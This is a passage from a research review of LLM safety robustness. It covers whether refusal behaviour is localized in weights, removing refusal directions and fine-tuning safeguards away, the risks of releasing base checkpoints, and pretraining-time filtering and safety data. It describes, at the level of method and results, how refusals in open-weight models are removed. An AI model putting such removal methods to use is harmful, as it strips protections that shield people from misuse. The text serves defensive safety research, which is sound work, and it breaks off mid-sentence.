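Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding "safety regions", the parts of a model that matter most for refusal. They argue that changing a real safety region should change the model's safety, that the change should leave its other abilities intact, and that different sets of harmful requests should lead to the same region. Earlier work had partly checked the first two conditions, so the team concentrated on the third.

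They ran each method with ten sets of requests, then divided the number of weights that appeared in all ten resulting regions by the number that appeared in at least one. Identical regions would score 1. They then removed the weights that the same method marked as important for harmless instructions and measured the overlap again.

| What the method selects | Overlap | Overlap after removing shared weights |
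|---|---|---|
| Weights, by effect on the training loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, by effect on the layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The fourth method selects whole layers, and the team could not reproduce its results. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable region.

That conclusion is fair, but an overlap of 1 is a demanding standard. In one test on Llama 2 7B, the regions, each containing the top 1% of the weights, had an overlap of 0.29, or 0.18 after the removal. Ten random selections of 1% would share almost no weights. So there seems to be a core of weights that matter for many kinds of harmful request, with a boundary that depends on the data. Nine of the ten sets came from a single source, and the overlap dropped noticeably when the team added the remaining one.

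Other work looks for sensitive directions instead of individual weights. *SafeAnchor* (2026) measures how strongly small changes to an adapter affect safety and finds that a few directions dominate, which it takes as confirmation that safety is low-rank. This alone is weak evidence that safety can be separated, because other abilities may show the same pattern. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals with science questions. The most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. The top five directions per block accounted for 66% and 52%. Safety is therefore somewhat more concentrated than science, but these figures do not show whether the two sets of directions are distinct.

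Guo and colleagues also studied models whose refusals broke down after a short fine-tune on harmless data. When they decoded the models' intermediate activations as if they were the final output, refusal words still became more likely in the later layers, but compliance words became even more likely. Starting the model's reply with a refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights. Much of what produces refusal therefore survives the fine-tune, which may be why small repairs can work so well.

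The team locates the failure in the last layers, partly because replacing the activation there with one from the safe model restored refusal most effectively. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an activation near the end of the network already contains the results of all earlier layers. Replacing that activation would restore refusal whichever layers had computed it.

### What a separable safety component would have to show

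In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) agree with Ponkshe and colleagues, whom they cite, that safety is spread over many individual weights, but they argue that a change of coordinates can concentrate it. For example, suppose safety depends on the sum of two weights, a + b. Freezing a does not protect it, because training can still change b. If we describe the same weights by their sum and their difference, we can freeze the sum and train only the difference.

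Their method finds suitable coordinates by applying SVD to the inputs each layer receives when the model reads harmful requests paired with refusals. It then freezes the coordinates that matter most for those refusals and fine-tunes the rest. The next table shows the harm score of a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on a new task, averaged over four kinds of attack.

| What stays frozen | Harm score (lower is safer) |
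|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4 |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4 |
| 10% of the new coordinates | 14.7 |

Freezing a tenth of the new coordinates protected safety better than freezing half of the original weights. So the choice of directions matters a great deal, and Ponkshe and colleagues may have tested poor ones by ranking directions by the size of the change in post-training. But the result shows only that a model can learn a new task without disturbing the frozen coordinates. Those coordinates may still support other abilities besides safety.

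The filtered safety vectors of Zhou and colleagues come closer to separating safety from other skills, because they restored refusals with little loss of those skills. Zhou and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the underlying directions are stable during fine-tuning and isolated from general abilities. Their results do not contradict those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because neither their vector nor their filter comes from the instruct-minus-base difference.

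The stronger claim requires the filter to beat an equal number of random directions scaled to the same total size. Otherwise, the filter might preserve skills simply by making the update smaller. The closest comparison in the main experiments is with DARE, which deletes random entries of an update and enlarges the rest. With the update from jailbreak training, DARE raised refusals as much as the filter did but cut the instruction-following score from 82 to 46, while the filter preserved the score. This suggests that the choice of directions matters, but the size of the update could also contribute, since DARE keeps the update at roughly its full strength and the filter does not.

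A convincing demonstration would also need to show that removing the component weakens refusal and nothing else. The separation would have to hold for new kinds of harmful requests and after further training.

Further training may be the hardest condition. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyze a model in which safety depends on a few sensitive directions. Harmless fine-tuning at first avoids these directions, so the first step does no damage, but the curvature of the new task's loss can gradually bend the path toward them. Early in training, the distance moved along them grows with the square of the training time t, and the decline in safety grows with the square of that distance, or t⁴. The theorem assumes that safety is concentrated in a few directions, so it is not evidence for that claim. But it shows that protecting a model against the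 first steps of an update may not be enough.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves that sparse autoencoder features can reveal a safety subspace that cannot be recovered exactly from ordinary activations. The proof also assumes that a set of safety-relevant features exists.

There is some direct evidence that safety is partly separable in activations. Steering a model toward a trait such as sycophancy can make it less safe as a side effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) identifies the part of each steering vector that causes this. Removing the average of these parts for three other traits from a sycophancy vector cut the increase in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points, and the steering still worked. Removing the part computed for the sycophancy vector itself eliminated the whole increase. The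 harmful parts of different vectors therefore overlap but are not identical.

### Refusal removal as a measuring tool

Some researchers already treat removing refusal as a clean way to isolate safety. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether safety training makes answers less helpful in some languages than in others. They compared four instruct models of 27 to 72 billion weights with versions of the same models that lacked the refusal direction. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound risky, in English and five other languages. They defined the "safety cost" as how often GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, rated the version without the direction more helpful.

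For most models, the penalty was larger in other languages than in English. The gap averaged 19.3 points for Gemma 3 and 10.9 for Qwen2.5, or 13.3 and 8.0 when the team compared only answers of similar length. Refusals explained only part of the gap. Even when both versions answered, the judge often preferred the one without the refusal direction because its answer was more informative.

This measures what a model loses from safety training only if removing the direction undoes all the effects of that training and changes nothing else. Showing that the direction controls refusal does not establish this. Safety training may also have changed the model's tone or caution in ways that remain after the removal, and the removal may change things unrelated to safety.

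Yoon and colleagues checked this in two ways. On general multilingual tests, removing the direction affected other languages about as much as English, with average differences of 0.6 to 1.9 points depending on the model. They also trained two versions of the Qwen3 8B base model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary ones, so this comparison did not involve removing refusal. The table compares the performance loss attributed to safety in this experiment with the loss found by removing the refusal direction in the larger Qwen3 32B.

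| Language | Trained with and without safety data (8B) | Refusal direction removed (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

English ranks highest under both methods, but their results for Chinese differ by 14 points. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the developer's safety training covered Chinese more thoroughly than theirs did. That is plausible, though the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

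A bigger limitation is that Qwen3 is the only one of the four models in which the loss from safety training is largest in English. The team attributes this to safety training that barely takes effect in other languages. Safety training on English data alone should produce the same pattern, so the controlled experiment supports the method in a case where the main finding does not hold. For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, where the loss does seem larger for speakers of other languages, the evidence still depends on the assumption that removing refusal isolates safety. The team acknowledges that the removal may slightly affect other abilities. Training a matched pair from one of those base models, with safety data in all six languages, would be a stronger test.

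## Does publishing both checkpoints make safeguards easier to remove?

With current safeguards, publishing the base model adds little to what someone can do with the instruct model alone. Yoon and colleagues, for example, needed only finished instruct models to make versions without refusals. Having both models does allow a few extra methods, and the base model could become the weak point if developers learn to make an instruct model's refusals harder to remove.

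### Three ways to release a model

A developer that has trained both checkpoints can publish either one or both.

| Public checkpoints | Can people remove refusals? | Can people move safety to other models? | What can auditors learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct only | Yes | Yes, with safety vectors and adapters, but not with a chat vector | How the finished model behaves and represents refusal |
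| Base only | There are no trained refusals to remove | Not until someone adds safety training | What the model learned in pretraining |
| Both | Yes, with the same methods and a few that use the pair | Yes, also with a chat vector | All of this, and what post-training changed |

The usual methods for removing refusals need only the instruct model, so publishing the base checkpoint as well adds danger only if it makes removal clearly easier. Arditi and colleagues switched off most refusals in 13 chat models using those models' own activations. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards of instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, also without a base checkpoint.

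A base model has no safety training to undo. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the announcement of a base model from a European research consortium, warns that the model has "no refusal behaviour" and that nobody has aligned it or filtered it for safety. Base models refuse some harmful requests by imitating an assistant, but someone who post-trains one without safety examples can get an assistant that has never learned to refuse reliably. This route needs only the base model, so it exists whether or not the instruct model is also published.

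Starting from a base model is more work than altering an instruct model, because an outsider would have to teach it the skills that the developer's post-training supplies. Poolside's model card for *Laguna M.1-base*, the base version of a large coding model, states that the model has no instruction-following, reasoning or tool-calling behavior. A person who wants help with a cyberattack needs those skills, which the instruct model already has.

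The weight difference is not much use for removing refusals. Subtracting all of it from the instruct model gives back the base model, which anyone who can do the subtraction already has. Subtracting part of it can weaken safety while keeping more of the trained skills. But a cleaner result would require isolating the part of the difference responsible for safety, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no set of directions that does this.

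### The case against pairing

*Emulated Disalignment* (2024) showed that someone with access to both models could use them to produce harmful text without any training. But if the instruct model is public anyway, publishing the base model too can't make the safeguards much easier to remove. Projecting out the instruct model's refusal direction also needs no training, and it ends most refusals with little loss of knowledge or math ability.

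An attacker could also compare the two checkpoints to find what to disable, as an auditor does to find what changed. So far, the comparison has been a worse guide to refusal than the instruct model alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, most refusals survived when Nakamura removed the three main directions of the instruct-minus-base difference in activations, but almost none did when Du and colleagues removed the model's own refusal direction. The gap is large, although the two studies used different requests and Nakamura was measuring how concentrated the change is rather than looking for the most effective edit.

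The argument for withholding the base model becomes much stronger if safeguards improve. The cost of getting a capable model without refusals is the cost of the cheapest available route:

cost = min(C(instruct), C(base), C(both))

where each C is the cost of a route that starts from the checkpoints in brackets. Suppose removing refusals from an instruct model costs $100 and building an equally useful assistant from its base model costs $10,000. Publishing the base model then changes nothing, since the cheapest route still costs $100. Now suppose a new training method raises the cost of altering the instruct model to $1 million. If the base model is public, an attacker can ignore the new safeguard and pay $10,000. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any safeguard that exists only in the instruct checkpoint. More durable safeguards would therefore have to start in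 pretraining, or the developer would have to keep the base model private.

Another reason for caution is that a developer cannot take back a published base model if someone discovers a better way to exploit the base and instruct models together. A developer that withholds the base model can still publish it later, but in the meantime auditors cannot study post-training directly, and developers working in neglected languages cannot compute a chat vector.

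Giving the base model only to selected researchers preserves some of these benefits. Poolside's *Laguna S 2.1-base* describes such an arrangement, in which the base model is not public but researchers can request access. This is enough for a model diffing study if Poolside approves the researchers, though an auditor who needs the developer's permission is less independent than one who can download the files.

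Withholding the base model may not keep it secret. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered a model's original weights from several low-rank fine-tunes of it. This does not show that anyone can recover the base model behind an ordinary instruct model, because full post-training can change the weights in ways that are not low-rank.

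### What removal exposes

How much harm a model can do without its refusals depends on what it knows. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated this by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is accuracy times compliance after the safeguards are removed, minus the same product before removal.

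The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose from about 55% with 1 billion weights to about 85% with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. The table applies this change to the smallest and largest models, assuming for simplicity that compliance rises from 4% to 95% in both.

| Model size | Accuracy | Capability before removal | Capability after removal | Safety gap |
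|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The gap grows with size because larger models can answer more questions correctly once they stop refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen2.5 family. With safeguards in place, the product stayed below 0.05 for every Llama model except one with 70 billion weights, which complied more often than the others to begin with. A developer that tests only the finished model would therefore miss the growth.

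The measure is crude. A model that knew nothing but answered everything would still score 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Correcting for this would make the trend steeper, since the largest model is 60 points above chance and the smallest only 30. The product also relies on models answering dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and the team notes that it will overstate the danger if they don't. Fine-tuning, one of the study's two removal methods, also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, and larger models lost less.

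Removing the safety behavior left accuracy unchanged, so the safety training in these models seems to suppress answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. Most of that knowledge presumably comes from pretraining. A public instruct model therefore exposes it whether or not the base model is also public. Publishing only the base model exposes it too, but in a form that is harder to use.

### How common removal is

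People remove refusals from open-weight models on a large scale. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched the main public sites for sharing models and code. It found 3,471 modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies of them, dating from January 2024 to March 2026. Most of the copies are compressed versions that run on ordinary computers.

At least 1,055 people or groups had published originals, and 61% of them had published only one. Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. Because other people host the copies, taking down an original does not remove the model from circulation. Late in the period, production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338, after software automated work that had required some technical knowledge.

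The company also identified 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models. It judged 411 (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classified the rest as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each.

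New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before the jump in the number of modified models and coincided with easier ways to install them, so convenience seems to matter more than the number of models available.

These figures measure activity rather than harm. They count repositories, some of which may hold the same weights, and miss anything people keep private. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results. The company's classification of an application as malicious is a judgment about its purpose and does not show that anyone used it successfully. About 41% of the modified repositories were for models with 3 to 8 billion weights. These models are easy to run at home but, according to the safety-gap results, expose less than larger models of the same family.

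The census does not compare models with and without a public base checkpoint. Two model families account for roughly 60% of the modified repositories. Their developers usually publish both checkpoints, but both families are also very widely used, which is a simpler explanation for their large share. A fair test would compare models of the same size, age and popularity, some published with their base model and some without. If publishing the base model made removal much easier, the models published with it should have more modified versions per download.

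### Who publishes what

Developers differ on paired release, and some make different choices for different models.

| Model | Developer | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | Both, and the stages in between |
| Laguna M.1 | Poolside | Both |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Alibaba | Both |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Google | Both |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | Base, with an instruct version to follow |
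| Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside | Instruct, with the base model for researchers on request |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | Instruct, apparently without the base model at launch |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Instruct |
| Phi-3 and Phi-4 | Microsoft | Instruct |

Developers usually present base models as material for research and further training. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends its base model for fine-tuning and experiments and advises against using it as a chatbot. It also trained the chat format's special markers into the model so that people can adapt it more efficiently. So, like the Olmo 3 base model, it is not an entirely clean starting point for subtraction.

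OpenEuroLLM published its base model first, with intermediate checkpoints, training data and code, and said a post-trained version would follow within weeks. Once it does, both models will be public. The base model will be no more dangerous than before, and users of the post-trained version will get whatever safety training the consortium adds.

It is harder to explain why Poolside released both versions of Laguna M.1, under a license that permits commercial use and modification, but withheld the base version of Laguna S 2.1. Size alone cannot be the reason, because M.1 has 225 billion weights and S 2.1 has only 118 billion. Demand for base models may also be modest. One listing showed about 2,710 downloads of the post-trained Laguna M.1 and 338 of its base version.

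Microsoft withheld the Phi base models for safety reasons, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues. Commercial motives are plausible in other cases, because a base model can give competitors a more flexible starting point and reveals more about the developer's pretraining.

The word "base" can also cause confusion. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announces a model with 975 billion weights and calls it a good base for customization, meaning a starting point for fine-tuning, not a model before post-training. Soon after the release, a user asked on the model's download page whether the company would publish the base weights, which suggests that it had not.

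### Testing the worst case before release

Users can remove refusals from any open-weight instruct model, so a developer can learn more about the risk by removing them itself. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might, and then compared it with other open and closed models.

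Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, an earlier closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models and did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Such a test also answers part of the question about publishing both checkpoints. If a model is acceptable to release even after someone has trained it for harm, the decision to release it doesn't depend on its refusals. Publishing the base model would then add risk only if it were a better starting point for harmful training than the instruct model. That seems unlikely when the task requires reasoning or tool use, but a developer could check by running the same test on both checkpoints.

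Thinking Machines Lab took a similar approach with Inkling and a smaller version of it. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, work by four outside organizations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the models could do. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

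Thinking Machines Lab proposes a staged release for more capable models. A developer might begin with monitored access through an API, let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, or give vetted security teams early access. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company argues that this gives defenders time to prepare, and that a model too risky to publish today may become safe enough as defenses improve. It also acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that every expansion of access reaches more people who could misuse them.

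A developer could stage the release of checkpoints in the same way, by publishing the instruct model first, letting selected researchers study the pair, and publishing the base model later if they find no serious new way to exploit it. Unlike most stages in the company's proposal, this study would begin after the instruct weights were public, so it could limit only the additional risk from the base model.

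DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, set conditions on December 3, 2026 for releasing the weights of its most capable models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy assigns each model one of three tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

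| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A documented safety margin below the company's red lines |

A more detailed Chinese-language account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), adds that for L2 models the company must prefer safeguards that still work after release and consider publishing in stages. An internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the decision.

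The policy requires DeepSeek to test every open-weight candidate without the filters that protect its website and API. TechNode notes that other people could run the model this way. The test is still weaker than OpenAI's if the model keeps its trained refusals during the evaluation, because an attacker can remove those too. Neither account mentions a separate rule for base models. A base model might do worse than its instruct version on the same tests because it doesn't follow instructions, and so be placed in a lower tier than its knowledge warrants.

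All three developers judge a model partly by what others have already published. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But the standard can drift over many releases. If ten successive models each exceed the previous best by 5%, the last is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as capable as the best model before them. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

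The policy's status is unclear. DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by December 4, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news article that gives no reason for the removal. It also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced plans to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks. If they do this before or during pretraining, the base model will lack the ability too, and publishing it will not undo the protection.

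## Training safety that survives changes to the weights

Most models learn to refuse harmful requests in post-training, so their safety behavior is mostly in the weight difference, and someone who starts from the base model avoids it. If a developer trains safety into the base model instead, the base and instruct models both have it. It then cancels out of the weight difference, so reversing post-training does not remove it.

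### Refusing and not knowing

Developers who try to make safety training survive changes to the weights have one of two aims. Some want the model to keep refusing dangerous requests after its weights change, even if it could answer them. Others want to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Dombrowski and colleagues used a formula in which dangerous capability is accuracy times compliance, so the first approach lowers compliance and the second lowers accuracy.

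Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions about weapons correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is the product of the two, 0.04, and raising compliance to 95% would raise it to 0.76. A model without the knowledge gets 25% right by guessing, so at 95% compliance it would score only 0.24, all of it from guesses. An attacker can remove a refusal without teaching the model anything about weapons, but has to supply missing knowledge through further training or in the prompt.

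Removing text from the pretraining data seems to work better for knowledge than for dispositions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) discusses two earlier studies that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can become toxic or compliant without learning any precise facts, while specialist scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, similarly says that filtering may do more to prevent complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text.

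### Teaching refusal during pretraining

A developer can build a disposition to refuse by adding safety material to the pretraining data as well as removing harmful text. Maini and colleagues did this for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. They started with the web text used to train SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size, and scored each document for risk. They rewrote moderately unsafe documents in a safer form with more context, and turned highly unsafe ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses or into educational articles. They also tagged harmful content.

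*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested six versions of this model, trained with different parts of the recipe, and four ordinary open-weight models. The study suppressed a refusal direction in each model and compared its responses to 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the suppression.

The version trained with the full recipe still refused most harmful requests and lost the fewest refusals of the six. Filtering alone gave little protection. The version with rewritten documents but no tags or refusal dialogues had refused the most harmful requests before the edit, but lost many of those refusals. A high refusal rate therefore does not reliably predict how well the refusals will survive an edit.

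Agnihotri and colleagues think that combining several kinds of safety data spreads refusal over many internal features, so that no single direction controls it. They did not measure this, and their edit may have been weak, since Qwen3, one of the ordinary models, lost no refusals either. As described, their method subtracts each group's average before looking for a direction, which removes the difference of means that most other studies rely on. The experiment is better evidence about which ingredients help than about how much protection they give. It covers only one small model size and did not test fine-tuning.

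### Safety text at the end of pretraining

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so it would help if changing only the last part of pretraining were enough. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took an OLMo 2 checkpoint with 1 billion weights that had seen 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it on 500 million more tokens, using a different source for each copy. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse, and the same direct preference optimization, which rewarded general helpfulness.

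After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety copies refused about equally often, so tests at that stage would not have revealed that the safety copy would lose less of its refusal behavior in later training. Preference training then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

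The safety text had to come last. For three sets of harmful requests, the table shows how many points of refusal each copy lost in preference training. The last two rows use the same material in opposite orders.

| Last stretch of pretraining | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest (unsafe prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
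| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |

The benefit nearly disappears in models with much more pretraining. The same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. (The first figure is slightly above the 8.2 points implied earlier because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.) The effect seems to depend on the safety text's share of all training, since using less safety text at the 49-billion-token checkpoint weakened it in much the same way. Matching the original 1% share after 4 trillion tokens would require about 40 billion tokens of safety text, but the corpus in this experiment had 219 million distinct tokens.

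The surviving refusals were also indiscriminate, since the safety copy refused more harmless requests than the web copy. When a classifier scored harm instead of refusal, there was at most a weak difference between the two copies. Lu and colleagues studied how refusals survive a developer's own later training, so their results provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

### Passing pretrained safety to an ordinary model

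Making SafeLM safe also made it much less capable. After the same post-training, it averages 27% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 48% for SmolLM2, and on two of them it does little better than guessing. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (*Can Native Safety Travel?*, 2026) tried to keep the safety without this loss of ability. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was the base version of SafeLM, and the students were ordinary base models.

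The student writes its own responses to prompts from the safety pretraining data. At each token, training reduces the gap between the two models' predictions:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. The gap is zero if they agree. If the student gives a harmful continuation 90% and a safe one 10%, and the teacher does the reverse, D is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.76. Ordinary instruction training runs alongside this to preserve the student's abilities.

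The team then fine-tuned every model on grade-school math. The table shows the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after that fine-tuning, and the average score on the four ability tests.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48% |
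| SmolLM2 1.7B, distilled on the teacher's responses | 0.3% | 15.5% | 47% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, distilled on its own responses | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary safety post-training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, distilled on its own responses | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety post-training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, distilled on its own responses | 0.4% | 11.9% | 55% |

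Distillation helped only when the student learned on its own responses, probably because the teacher then corrected the student's own mistakes. The teacher's pretraining also mattered, as attack success after the math training was 15.8% with a teacher that had only ordinary safety post-training. The distilled SmolLM2 has normal abilities, so its safety cannot be explained by being too weak to give a useful harmful answer. This eases the doubt that SafeLM seems safe partly for that reason.

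The protection is weak against deliberate attack. When harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, the distilled SmolLM2 answered 51% of a separate set of harmful requests, compared with 57% for the version with ordinary safety training. From 20% upward, the two were equally unsafe. SafeLM itself answered only 23% of the requests when harmful examples made up 20% of the data, and 41% when they made up 40%.

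The student acquires the distilled safety after pretraining, so it is part of the weight difference, and the student's base model has none of it. Distillation may therefore help developers avoid losing refusals by accident, but it doesn't protect a model whose base version is public. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher and leave model merging, pruning and quantization to future work.

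### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues ran the main test of filtering training data to remove knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% to 9% of all documents. A milder version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

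They measured knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and showed no clear loss of general abilities.

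Next, the team simulated an attacker who has the weights by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best post-training defenses. One such defense, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own activations on dangerous subjects. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

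O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the team included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defense worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team points out that a person who can find the text could also read it without a model. This is less reassuring when a capable model can search for many documents and combine them.

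Later tests suggest that the resistance depends heavily on the subject and the measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with up to 1 billion weights. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of all tokens, then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed only 0.10 million tokens.

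They then added a second safeguard. At regular intervals during pretraining, they took one training step in the opposite direction, which made some of the removed medical text less probable. This raised the figure about 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens. The improvement was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work better at larger scale. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining.

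The gap between 0.10 million tokens and the 300 million in the earlier study is probably largely because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which takes much less text than learning the facts behind specialist questions. The medical models were also smaller. Neither figure is a general estimate of how long filtering lasts.

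*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering was also relatively easy to reverse in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Protein sequences are available in public databases, so an attacker may not face the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues rely on. The paper suggests limiting access to models and data as additional safeguards.

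*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents and finds that this becomes more effective as models grow. It also warns that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful in the prompt.

### Defenses added in post-training

A developer with a finished base model can still try to make the instruct model's safeguards harder to remove, but progress has been slow. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues called technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature". They noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, which is training a model to lose particular knowledge.

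Tamper-resistant training, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, assumes an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them. The developer simulates such attacks during training and adjusts the model so that the safeguard survives them. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations in which the method resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's text noticeably less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left the method out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. A developer can simulate only a limited range of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one or train for longer. It is not yet known whether simulating a broader range would work without becoming too expensive.

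Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, consider accidental damage instead of a deliberate attacker. Users often quantize a model, meaning that they round its numbers so that it needs less memory, and this can weaken refusals. The proposed remedy is a short extra stage of zeroth-order optimization after ordinary safety training. Instead of computing a gradient, the method measures the loss f at two points on either side of the current weights θ, along a random direction v:

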